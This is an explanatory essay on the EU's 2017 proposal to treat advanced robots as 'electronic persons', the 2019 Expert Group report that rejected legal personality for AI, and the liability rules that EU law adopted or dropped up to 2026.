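# The EU Expert Group's 2019 report on AI liability and its rejection of legal personality for autonomous systems

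## The 2017 proposal for electronic persons and the opposition to it

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested to the European Commission that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" who pay for the damage they do. Sixteen legal experts appointed by the Commission rejected this idea in November 2019 in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, their report on who should pay when artificial intelligence causes harm. They concluded in finding 8 that autonomous systems need no legal personality for the purposes of liability.

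### Legal persons and kinds of liability

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties in one's own name. Both humans and companies have it. A delivery company owns its vans, signs its own contracts and can sue in court, and it stays the same legal person even if all its shareholders sell their shares. It also owes its own debts. Under limited liability, creditors can claim only the company's assets, not its owners', so a shareholder risks only what she invested. But a company has far fewer rights than a human and cannot, for example, vote or marry. Lawmakers choose which rights and duties go with personality, and much of the dispute over robots is about that choice.

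If a company's van hits a cyclist because the driver was looking at his phone, the driver owes compensation for his carelessness, which is called fault liability. Under vicarious liability, the company owes it too because the driver was working for it, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many European countries also impose strict liability on a vehicle's keeper, who must pay without being at fault because using a vehicle creates risk. If the brakes failed, the manufacturer may have to pay under product liability, a form of strict liability that the EU harmonised in a 1985 directive. The cyclist must then prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the van has no driver, the rules on careless drivers and their employers no longer apply, while those on keepers and manufacturers still work more or less as before.

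The Parliament could not rewrite any of these rules alone. As a rule, only the Commission can propose EU laws. The Parliament may request a proposal by a majority of all its members, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses.

### From the draft of 2016 to the vote

The request began with Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist who was rapporteur, the member who drafts a text for a committee. Her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) went further than the Parliament eventually did. She wrote that robots' autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient, and she wanted new rules on how a machine could itself be held "partly or entirely" responsible for its actions. She also asked whether robots belonged in one of the existing categories of natural persons, legal persons, animals and objects, or needed their own.

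The draft's clause on electronic persons included the phrase "specific rights and obligations", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Europe's robots to become 'electronic persons'* (2016). The German engineering association VDMA, whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, said the plans were too complicated and premature.

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the text in January 2017 by 17 votes to two, with two abstentions, as Verdict reported. By then its members had toned down the reasoning, removing the passage on the machine's own responsibility and the list of categories. The committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) states only that autonomy "questions whether the ordinary rules on liability are sufficient". The electronic-persons clause that the whole Parliament adopted also omits the word "rights", leaving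 only a duty to make good damage. That omission matters for some of the objections below.

Sources differ on the count of the plenary vote of 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's press release of that day, *Robots et intelligence artificielle* (2017), reports 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the Parliament's online database of procedures, reports 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The figures from the day of the vote are probably right, though Agence Europe may have copied them from the press release. Both counts exceed the 376 votes, out of 751 members, needed for a request to the Commission.

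### The reasoning of the resolution

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* opens its case on liability by stating that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be treated as a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, owner or user (recital AB). The existing rules cover cases where the harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it (recital AD). Where a robot takes its own decisions, the Parliament reasoned, those rules would no longer identify the party who must pay (recital AF). The Parliament had the same concern about contracts, since a machine might choose its own counterparties and negotiate terms (recital AG).

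In Recitals AH and AI, the Parliament argued that existing product liability law was not enough for robots. It said that the 1985 directive covers only "manufacturing defects", and that a robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody could foresee.

These recitals show that some liability rules needed repair, but not that no human or company could be held liable. Recital AD itself accepts that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on anyone having foreseen the harm. If the law makes the keeper of a driverless van strictly liable, a cyclist hit by the van does not need to find out why it swerved. The directive also covered more than recital AH suggests. It treated a product as defective if it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which includes bad design as well as bad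 assembly. There was still a gap, because a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale, and that defence is easier to raise for a machine that keeps learning after its sale.

### How paragraph 59 fits together

In paragraph 59, the European Parliament listed six options, (a) to (f), that the Commission should "explore, analyse and consider" when assessing the impact of a future law. They are best read as parts of one scheme for compensating victims.

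Option (a) would require producers or owners of certain kinds of robot to take out insurance, as car owners do. Option (b) adds a compensation fund, which would cover damage when insurance was missing but would also serve other purposes. Option (c) would encourage contributions by allowing limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into the fund or joined in taking out insurance. Option (d) leaves open whether there would be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors would pay a single fee when the robot was sold or regular sums over its life. Option (e) would give each robot a number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits of its liability for damage to property.

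The options before (f) would already give the robot much of what a small company has: money set aside for its debts, backers whose losses are capped, and an entry in a public register. Option (f) adds that, "in the long run", the most sophisticated robots could have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A victim could then sue the robot itself, but the money would still have to come from insurance and the fund.

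The Parliament did not, then, ask the Commission to create electronic persons. It asked the Commission to study them, as one possibility among six. In paragraph 56 it insisted that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and added that a robot's trainer should carry more responsibility the longer the training and the greater the robot's autonomy. The annex, which sets out what the requested directive should contain, includes compulsory insurance and a fund but has no word on electronic persons in its passage on liability. Nor would every AI system have qualified, since the Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support" and so left out pure software. (The Parliament itself dropped the idea in 2020.)

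Paragraph 52 fits awkwardly with option (c). It forbids any reduction in compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the damage, except where the damage is to property. Option (c) offers contributors limited liability without distinguishing property damage from other damage. On a charitable reading, the limit was meant only for property damage, which would fit the wording of (e), but the Parliament never said so explicitly.

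### The debate in the chamber

On the day before the vote, Delvaux began by assuring the chamber that robots are not humans and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. The record of the debate, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), shows that members still had two objections, which they often mixed. One was that the new status would raise machines to the level of people. The Czech liberal Dita Charanzová called electronic persons "pure science fiction", and the German conservative Arne Gericke called them a bioethical no-go. The other objection was that the status would let people escape responsibility. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of a far-right group, warned that it would free manufacturers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, disliked both electronic personality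 and strict liability because they moved responsibility away from the individual user.

The Austrian socialist Evelyn Regner pointed out to Gericke that companies have legal personality too, and asked whether he had read the text. He replied that he did not want a car to end up with legal personality while its manufacturer escaped liability. This objection is different from the bioethical one and better, because it would apply in full even if nobody confused the legal status with being human.

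Supporters spoke of compensating victims. Explaining his vote the next day, in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), the Latvian socialist Andrejs Mamikins said that the status would help them "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed". Gericke had urged his colleagues to back amendments against the clause, and Pavel Svoboda, a Czech Christian democrat, had also promised to support changes because he thought it too far from any foreseeable reality. The clause survived, but the majority struck out Delvaux's call for a debate on a universal basic income, which openly disappointed her. For the Commission, Carlos Moedas promised only wider consultation and more analysis before any conclusion about new laws.

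### Would a legal person be a kind of human?

The Parliament had already received expert advice against the idea. Nathalie Nevejans (2016), a lawyer at the University of Artois, examined Delvaux's draft in *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee. She found legal personality for robots unhelpful and inappropriate, and thought that its advocates had taken their picture of robots from fiction. In her view, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own could not take part in legal life unless a human controlled it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted her warning that with an electronic person "humankind would likely be demoted to the rank of a machine".

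Nevejans also signed an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. It had 156 signatories at first, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists, and 257 by 8 June. They first disputed the claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots, which they said rested on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do. That argument depends on the capabilities of robots in 2018 and is now dated. In the rest of the letter, which is about law, the signatories rejected three models on which lawmakers might base the new status.

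They argued against the natural-person model on the ground that a robot with the status of a human would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The objection holds only for that model, because it depends on personality bringing a full set of human rights, and a company is a legal person without them. The Parliament had asked about a status with one stated duty and no stated rights. Someone could still fear that a narrow status would widen over time, or that the word "person" would mislead the public, as Nevejans did when she wrote of the signal it would send. Those worries are about politics and language, and they need separate evidence.

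The signatories objected to the company model because a company always has humans to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. This is a stronger objection, since somebody must receive court papers, hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle. But a statute could require every electronic person to have a human representative, much as companies must have directors. The objection therefore shows that an electronic person would need people to act for it, but not whether it would be worth having once those people were in place.

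The last model was the trust, an arrangement mainly of English law in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. The signatories found it too complicated, and pointed out that it would again need a human trustee and would not solve the liability problem. These objections count against trusts as a route to legal personality. They are much weaker against the compensation fund in paragraph 59, which also puts money under human management for the benefit of others but doesn't require a new legal person.

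### Who would escape paying?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, an AI researcher and two legal scholars, avoided the trouble with human rights. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), they accepted that a legal system can make almost anything a legal person and can assign the rights and duties of personality separately. A robot could therefore become a legal person, but they argued that it should not, because of what had happened with earlier legal fictions of this sort. People might use a robot to shield themselves from liability, and the robot might violate others' rights without anyone being able to hold it meaningfully accountable. They judged that these problems outweighed any moral interests the status could protect, which they thought highly uncertain.

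The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups, reached a similar view in its May 2017 opinion on artificial intelligence. It opposed any form of legal status for robots or AI because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The Committee reasoned that liability not only compensates victims but also gives makers a motive to build safe machines, which may vanish if the liability moves to the robot. It also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That is overstated, since limited liability exists so that shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts.

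The moral-hazard argument is the strongest objection, and it does not depend on what robots are like inside. Its force depends on whether the electronic person would pay instead of the manufacturer and owner or alongside them, which the Parliament left open. If it paid instead of them, they would have less reason to take care, and victims might face a defendant with no money. Most of this problem would disappear if it paid alongside them, but so would much of the proposal's appeal to industry. Option (c), which would limit contributors' liability, gave critics a fair reason to suspect the first arrangement. Compulsory insurance would give victims some protection, and premiums that rose with risk would restore some of the manufacturers' incentive to take care, but only to the extent that insurers could tell safe robots from dangerous ones.

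The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had appointed, also opposed legal personality. The group was separate from the sixteen liability experts. Its 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society, and included Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the Economic and Social Committee's opinion. In its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* of June 2019, the group urged policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots. It considered the idea fundamentally at odds with human agency, accountability and responsibility, and a significant moral hazard. The recommendation is only a few lines long and does not discuss whether a narrower status, backed by insurance, would fail in the same way.

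## The 2019 report's argument against legal personality

Five months after the High-Level Expert Group's recommendation, the sixteen liability experts spent less than two pages on the narrower status, a legal person with duties and money but few or no rights. They asked only whether making a robot a legal person, deserved or not, would help its victims get compensation.

### The experts and their mandate

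The Commission set up its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, a year after the 2017 resolution, and divided it into two formations. One dealt with the 1985 product liability directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had to assess whether liability rules in Europe still suited AI, advanced robotics and connected devices, and recommend any changes needed. The Commission let this formation's sixteen members look beyond existing national and EU laws, but confined them to liability outside contract, such as a driver's liability to a cyclist he injures, and told them to leave aside safety rules and technical standards.

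The members came from eleven European countries and met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. They compared national laws and, with the help of technical specialists, worked through six use cases: self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchains, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere, and drones. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Bertolini and Episcopo later criticised this range as too diverse. Because of this range, finding 8 includes autonomous systems without a physical body, whereas the Parliament had asked only about smart robots that have one.

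*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, the report of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, came out on 21 November 2019, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A notice at the front states that the report reflects only its authors' views and that the Commission is not responsible for its use. The experts shared some of the Parliament's worries. They found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that opaque, self-learning systems could make a justified claim hard to win or put the loss on the wrong party. However, they rejected legal personality as a remedy.

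### Pagallo's apples and oranges

Two of the members, Ryan Abbott and Ugo Pagallo, had already published on the legal status of AI, and the passage on finding 8 cites both. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, complained that the debate kept confusing legal personhood with a lesser status, which he called accountable agency. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations, often for somebody else, without being a legal person. Pagallo's main example was the slave in ancient Rome, whom the law treated as a thing but who played a crucial part in trade. A more recent example was the European Union, which had no legal personality for almost two decades.

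Roman law handled some of these dealings through the *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of a household let a slave manage. This kept the slave's bad bargains from ruining the master and gave the slave's trading partners something to claim against. Pagallo wanted lawmakers to consider a digital version for shared self-driving cars, comparable to the public funds that compensate victims of road accidents in Italy. He thought it might help where so many people and machines had contributed to the damage that nobody could work out who was responsible. He objected that the open letter of April 2018 had missed this option by considering only humans, companies and trusts as models for a robot's status.

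He called such funds the reasonable part of the 2017 resolution. He wanted to drop full personhood for the medium term because the AI systems of the day were not self-conscious and could not suffer. He thought the usefulness of the lesser status was an empirical question, which governments should settle through trials like those in Japan's special zones for robotics.

The experts cite Pagallo when they write that legal personality makes sense only if it helps the law cope with new technology. They adopt his practical attitude but not his method of using trials, and reason instead from a hypothetical car.

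### From bare duties to money

The experts first conceded a good deal to the Parliament. They pointed out that personality comes in degrees, and that even among humans the law may treat children differently from adults. A robot could have fewer rights than a company, and in theory it could have only duties. With this concession, they set aside the open letter's worry about human rights and considered the Parliament's proposal as written.

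However, civil liability ends in a payment, so a legal duty doesn't help a victim if the defendant has no assets. If a court ordered a penniless delivery robot to compensate a cyclist, the cyclist would win the case but receive no money. An electronic person would therefore need assets, and most of the remaining argument is about where they would come from.

The experts thought that victims already had someone to hold liable. They wrote that harm caused by even fully autonomous technologies is "generally reducible to risks" for which a human, a company or some other existing legal person can answer. Their argument does not depend on anyone being at fault. For example, a surgical robot may injure a patient through a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, although the hospital and its staff took every care. The law can still attribute the risk to the hospital, because the hospital chose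 to use the robot and benefits from it.

"Generally" leaves room for exceptions, though the executive summary omits the word and states flatly that existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. For the exceptions, the experts preferred new laws directed at individuals to a new category of legal person. Here they cite *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which Abbott and the legal philosopher Alex Sarch asked whether the criminal law should punish an AI directly when it does something criminal and no human is to blame. One of Abbott and Sarch's examples was a real program that artists gave 100 dollars in bitcoin a week, and which bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport online for an exhibition in Switzerland. They also imagined a program for buying student necessities that learned to buy Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

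They concluded that one could make a coherent case for punishing the AI, but that less disruptive measures would achieve much the same. Their main alternative was a law designating a "Responsible Person" for each AI. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, failing that the developer, and failing that the user. They also proposed a compensation fund, financed by a tax on owners, developers or users.

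Abbott and Sarch's article is mostly about crime, but it supports the experts' conclusion rather well. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, so there can easily be nobody to punish. Strict liability has no such requirement and should leave fewer victims without someone to compensate them. Abbott and Sarch admitted that their scheme would not cover a non-commercial program with no owner, no identifiable developer and no user, a case they thought rare and perhaps only hypothetical. Legal personality would help the victims of such a program only if the program had money, and it would have no backer to provide any.

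Somebody could supply the money for ordinary systems, and the experts insisted that any new legal personality should come with funds. But they argued that this would effectively cap liability, because a victim could not collect more than the fund contained. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means that they disregard a company's separate personality and make the people behind it pay. Based on this experience with companies, the experts expected victims to attempt "piercing the electronic veil" with robots. They cite an article by Bernhard Koch, another of the sixteen experts, for this point.

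The experts added that an electronic person's liability would be real only if it could acquire assets on its own. Lawmakers would then have to decide what legal capacity it had and how it carried out transactions. The experts did not detail these problems, but they might include who may sign for the system and what happens if it buys something by mistake.

The weakest part of the report's argument is the claim that electronic persons would have to be able to acquire assets themselves, which would require new rules on their legal capacity. A new company usually starts with other people's money and is still liable, and a fully insured car would not need to earn anything to pay claims. Lawmakers solved the problem of capacity for companies long ago by letting humans act for them. The need for new rules makes electronic persons harder to introduce, but it doesn't rule them out.

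### The car that pays its own debts

In Illustration 5, the experts imagine that a fully autonomous car is liable for accidents instead of its operator, the person who controls the risk of running the car and benefits from its use. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose an autonomous car with legal personality causes an accident with losses of 2 million euros and has 0.5 million in its account. The victims collect the 0.5 million, but they are still owed 1.5 million and have a strong incentive to sue whoever benefits from the car. If the courts allow this, the operator pays the missing 1.5 million, and the car's legal personality has achieved little except to add a second round of litigation. If the courts refuse, the victims bear three quarters of the loss.

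If the car instead has insurance for the full 2 million, the victims receive everything, but someone else has to pay the premiums because the car has no income. The experts write "someone (who?)" both times they mention the car's backers. The payer would probably be the operator or the manufacturer, who would also pay for insurance if they were liable themselves. Victims would be no better off than under existing rules, and the experts concluded that the car's legal personality would be "a mere formality".

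The smaller fund benefits the owner by lowering premiums. Suppose one car in 10,000 has such an accident each year. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, full cover costs 200 euros per car per year, whether the policy names the car or its owner. If the car's liability is capped at 0.5 million euros, cover costs 50 euros. The owner saves 150 euros a year, but the accidents cost as much as before, and the victims bear the difference.

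The owner also has less reason to make the car safer. A sensor that halved the risk of an accident would save 100 euros a year in premiums under full cover, but only 25 under the limited fund. If the sensor cost 60 euros a year, an owner who considered only the money would buy it under full cover but not under the limited fund. The Economic and Social Committee had warned of this moral hazard in 2017.

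If the car's assets don't cover the damage, either the victims bear the remaining loss or the operator pays as before. If they do, giving the car legal personality changes nothing.

### Is a cap such a bad thing?

The experts objected much less to caps elsewhere. They noted that strict liability is often capped, and that lawmakers often justify the cap as helping to make the risk insurable. Where insurers refuse to cover an unfamiliar technology, the experts suggested capping liability at a fixed amount, regularly adjusted, as a partial remedy. They also left open whether new forms of strict liability for AI should have caps. As a precedent for making people answer for their machines, they mention a Roman master's liability for wrongs done by his slave. That liability was limited too, because the master could hand over the slave instead of paying. A cap alone therefore can't be a decisive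 objection to electronic persons, since a victim who has lost 2 million euros and can recover only 0.5 million is equally badly off whether the limit is set by a statute or by the robot's assets.

When a statute caps an operator's strict liability, lawmakers choose the amount, and the victim can often still claim losses above the cap from an operator who was careless. A robot's backers, by contrast, might choose the smallest fund they could. But lawmakers could also set a minimum fund for electronic persons and preserve claims against careless operators.

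With those protections, the objection that victims would lose is no stronger than it is against any capped liability. But the objection that legal personality is unnecessary becomes stronger, because capped strict liability with compulsory insurance would give victims almost exactly what they would get from a robot with a compulsory minimum fund whose careless operator remains liable, and it would not require a new legal person. The argument therefore shows more convincingly that electronic persons are unnecessary than that they are harmful. In finding 8, the experts likewise wrote only that legal personality is "not necessary".

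A supporter could reply that a formality may still be useful. The experts observed that a self-driving car may interact with other cars, connected roads and several cloud services, so a victim may struggle to find out who is liable. If the car itself were liable, she would know whom to sue. The law can provide this advantage more simply, without making the car a legal person. The experts mention the United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer directly liable for accidents caused by an insured automated vehicle, so the victim has one obvious defendant with money.

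Pagallo's digital *peculium* has to pass the same test by doing something for victims that insurance and an ordinary guarantee fund cannot. He could say that finding 8 does not exclude it because it needs no legal personality, but a fund that pays for a car's accidents also runs out at some point, and somebody has to refill it.

### The limits of finding 8

The experts wrote that there was "currently" no need for legal personality, but did not explain what might change their minds. More autonomy would not be enough, since their reasoning already covers fully autonomous technologies. For their conclusion to change, AI would have to commonly cause harm that the law could not sensibly attribute to any human or company, even with new legislation.

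The finding also applies only "for the purposes of liability", which under the experts' mandate meant liability outside contract. The Parliament had also been thinking of contracts, since paragraph 59(f) mentions robots that deal independently with third parties. A reader could accept the report's argument about the self-driving car and still think that a program that negotiates and buys on its own needs some legal status. Much of Pagallo's case for accountable agency is about such dealings.

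The experts also explicitly took no position on the future development of company law, for example on whether an AI could sit on a board. Some companies had already announced such appointments. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, described how a Hong Kong venture capital firm named a program called Vital to its board in 2014, and how the Finnish company Tieto made one called Alicia T. a voting member of a management team in 2016. Lawmakers who wanted to give such appointments legal effect might have to grant the program some legal capacity, for reasons unrelated to accidents.

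The experts wrote only one sentence on ethics, saying that any sort of legal personality for these technologies may raise a number of ethical issues. They did not name the issues, and turned to what they considered more important, whether personality would be useful. The signatories of the open letter had argued from human dignity and human rights, but the experts cite the letter only to show that the Parliament's idea was controversial. They took no position on whether an AI could have moral status or deserve rights. Someone who believes that AI systems can suffer could consistently accept finding 8, because she would want personality to protect the AI, not to compensate its victims. New Zealand made the Whanganui river a legal person in 2017 to protect the river rather than to make it liable for damage.

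## The liability rules proposed instead, and their fate in EU law from 2020 to 2026

Finding 8 holds only if the victims of an autonomous machine can get compensation from a human or a company. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies therefore devoted most of its findings to adapting the existing kinds of liability. The experts thought no single rule could suit everything from a drone to a kettle, so they proposed several overlapping ones. EU law now includes much of what they wanted for manufacturers, but not the strict liability they wanted for the operators of delivery robots and similar machines.

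### Operators of risky machines

The experts wanted strict liability for machines that operate outside private spaces and typically cause significant harm, but not for a technology merely because it was new. Whether harm was significant depended on how often it might occur and how bad it might be. For the time being, this meant mainly cars, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. Smart home appliances would usually not qualify. A stationary surgical robot might not either, since it endangers few people and its patients have a contract with the hospital. But if a robot carrying heavy parts malfunctioned, left its factory and ran into a passer-by, the factory would have to pay even if nobody there had been careless.

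The experts found it harder to decide who should bear this liability. Human error used to cause most car accidents, but they expected malfunctions to cause most in future, and a manufacturer can do more about those than an owner. But the owner still decides when and where the car drives, and benefits from the trip. After long discussion, the experts replaced the traditional terms "owner", "user" and "keeper" with the more flexible "operator", meaning the person who controls the technology's operation and benefits from it.

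A self-driving car can have two operators. In Illustration 7, a private owner decides whether to take the car shopping or on a business trip, which makes her the frontend operator. The backend operator is the manufacturer or another company that supplies cloud navigation, updates the maps and software, and decides what maintenance the car needs. Strict liability falls on whichever operator has more control over the risk. The experts did not want to compare the operators' benefits, which are often very difficult to quantify. They expected the frontend operator to have more control in most cases, but less so as machines came to depend more on continuous support from a company.

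An injured pedestrian can hardly find out how a car's owner and the software company share control of it. The experts therefore wrote that lawmakers should ideally decide in advance which operator is liable. For highly automated cars, lawmakers could choose the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would take out the insurance and could recover the premiums through its fees.

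Bertolini and Episcopo objected that the operator rule adds defendants instead of naming one, because the manufacturer would remain liable for defects. After a crash, the victim might have claims against the manufacturer, a backend operator, the owner and the driver, and somebody would have to work out each one's share. The cost could deter people with small claims from suing. Others might sue the owner because she is a weaker opponent than the manufacturer. Bertolini and Episcopo wanted the law, for each kind of technology, to name one party that victims would always sue first and that could insure itself and spread the cost through prices.

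This is a good objection to a general rule under which a court decides after the accident who had more control. It is much weaker against a statute that names the operator beforehand, as the experts recommended for cars. Having several defendants also doesn't harm a victim if each owes her the full amount. The experts proposed this for companies that jointly supply one system, such as the maker of a smart alarm and the maker of the home hub it connects to. If the alarm failed during a burglary and the homeowner could show that one of these companies was responsible, but not which, she could claim the full amount from either. Bertolini and Episcopo considered extending this rule to operators and producers, but feared that victims would still sue the owner, who might not have the means to recover the money from the others.

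They also disputed the experts' boundary between risky and less risky machines. A smart-home device could burn down a house with guests inside, and trading or diagnostic software can do severe damage without moving. A doctor using such software might learn only in court which kind of liability applied. These examples are strong reasons not to use movement in public as the test, though a list of covered technologies would remove some of the uncertainty.

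### A robot compared with a surgeon

The experts proposed extending vicarious liability to machines that do the work of a human helper. If a hospital has to pay for a surgeon's mistake, it should not escape liability by giving the same task to a robot. The hospital in Illustration 12 is therefore liable for its robot's unforeseeable malfunction.

But in many countries an employer is vicariously liable only if the helper misbehaved, so courts would need a standard for a machine's conduct. The experts reached no final conclusion on this. They leaned towards applying the standard for human helpers until machines become better than humans at preventing harm, and then comparing each machine with similar ones on the market.

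Illustration 13 applies this to the surgical robot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human surgeon would have made a 10-centimetre cut and the best robots a 6-centimetre cut. If the hospital's robot cuts 20 centimetres, its misconduct is easy to establish. If it cuts 8, it has done better than the surgeon but worse than the best robots. The experts would then ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as one might ask whether it should have bought a better X-ray machine or employed extra doctors.

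Once robots outperform surgeons, vicarious liability starts to turn back into something like fault liability, because it then depends on the hospital's own care in choosing equipment. A patient injured by a decent but second-best robot might get nothing under this rule, and would have to rely on her contract with the hospital or a claim against the manufacturer.

### Updates, logs and insurance

The experts wanted product liability to cover software in any form, including apps, updates and cloud services. They also wanted producers to be liable for defects that arose after the sale, as long as they still controlled the updates. A carmaker would then be liable for a faulty update sent three years after the sale, and for failing to send a safety update when obliged to do so.

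Finding 14 also rejects the development-risk defence, which excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The experts' explanation is narrower than the finding, as it would remove the defence only where the producer could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. This limit may make little difference for self-learning machines, since anyone who sells one knows that it may learn something its designers did not plan.

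Victims would still generally have to prove what caused their harm, but the experts wanted to help them where the technology made proof unusually difficult. Producers would have to build in logging where it was useful and proportionate. The experts favoured it for self-driving cars but not for an AI-equipped doll, whose logs would have to include a child's conversations. In one example, two self-driving cars collide at a point where they would normally agree by radio which goes first. If one owner refuses to disclose her car's logs, the court presumes that her car agreed to let the other go first but went anyway. If her car failed to record the exchange, she is still liable but can recover the money from the manufacturer.

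Bertolini and Episcopo doubted that logs would help ordinary victims much. A manufacturer could avoid the presumption by handing over the data, while the victim would have to pay an engineer to interpret it. They suggested presuming both the defect and the causal link from the start, and letting the producer or operator disprove them. That would help people with small claims more than access to raw data would, but it would also make manufacturers pay in some cases where their product was not defective or had not caused the harm.

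The experts recommended compulsory insurance where harm might be frequent or severe and operators probably could not pay for it themselves, so that victims who won in court could collect their compensation. They did not want to require insurance for every machine, because requiring it for a machine that no insurer will cover effectively bans that machine. Where insurance was compulsory, they recommended a fund to pay for damage by uninsured or unidentified machines, citing the compensation fund in paragraph 59(b) of the Parliament's 2017 resolution. They kept this part of a scheme that had also raised the idea of electronic persons, but not the limited liability that the Parliament had considered for those who paid into the fund.

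### The Parliament's draft of October 2020

The Commission reacted cautiously and proposed no rules at first. In its February 2020 *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence, the Internet of Things and robotics*, it cited the experts' report and asked for views on easing the burden of proof. It also asked whether AI applications with a specific risk profile needed strict liability, perhaps combined with compulsory insurance.

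The Parliament went further on 20 October 2020, when it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution drafted by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. The resolution declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, which is essentially the argument of finding 8. The Parliament had reversed its position less than four years after asking the Commission to study electronic persons.

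The Parliament's draft regulation would have made operators strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk AI systems, which an annex would list. These operators could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, and they would need insurance. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. The Parliament adopted the experts' distinction between frontend and backend operators, but not their method of choosing which one would be liable. If a system had several operators, each would be liable to the victim for the full amount, and they would then divide the cost according to their control over the risk. A backend operator that was also the producer would instead fall under product liability law.

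This was an improvement for victims, who would no longer have to find out which operator had more control. The list of high-risk systems also dealt with part of the complaint about uncertainty. Bertolini and Episcopo still objected that the definition of AI was so broad that people might not know whether the rules for other systems applied to them.

The Parliament also capped the operator's strict liability at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for damage to property or certain other serious losses. People hurt in the same incident would share the maximum. If a self-driving bus injured four passengers, each with losses of 1 million euros, each would receive half a million from the operator, though they could also bring a product liability claim.

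### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a new product liability directive and, separately, an AI Liability Directive that would make it easier to sue under national fault rules. It did not adopt the Parliament's draft, and neither proposal included strict liability for operators.

Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a court could order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If a company refused, the court would presume a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. The proposal also included a presumption of causation. Suppose a company ignores its duty to supervise a delivery robot, and the robot hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to show that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent such harm, that the breach had probably influenced the robot's behaviour, and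 that this behaviour had caused the injury. The court could then presume that the breach had caused the behaviour, which is the link most likely to be hidden inside opaque software.

These rules resembled the experts' proposals on logs and causation, but they helped victims only where somebody was at fault. They would not help someone harmed by a robot that malfunctioned even though its operator had taken every care. The Commission put off that problem. It promised to consider, five years after the deadline for national laws, whether some operators needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

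In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", and it said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. That reason concerned the chances of a deal between the Parliament and national governments, not whether victims still needed help with proof or whether the experts had been right about operators.

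### The new Product Liability Directive

The other proposal became law in 2024 as Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive. It covers software, including AI, whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). heise online's *Update for liability law* gives the example of an accident caused by faulty software in an autonomous vehicle. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity remains exempt.

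As the experts recommended, the directive keeps manufacturers liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while the software is under their control. It protects consumers who lose data more than the experts had proposed. The experts wanted compensation only under certain conditions, such as when someone had destroyed the data intentionally or broken a law meant to protect it. Under the directive, consumers can claim for private data destroyed by a defective product without proving fault. The directive also removes the old 500-euro deduction for property damage and, according to DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a guide by the German chambers of commerce, sets no liability ceilings.

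The directive's rules on proof come close to finding 15, which would have reversed the burden of proving a defect where proof involved "disproportionate difficulties or costs". Article 10 allows a court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, especially because of technical complexity. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose or has broken mandatory safety rules.

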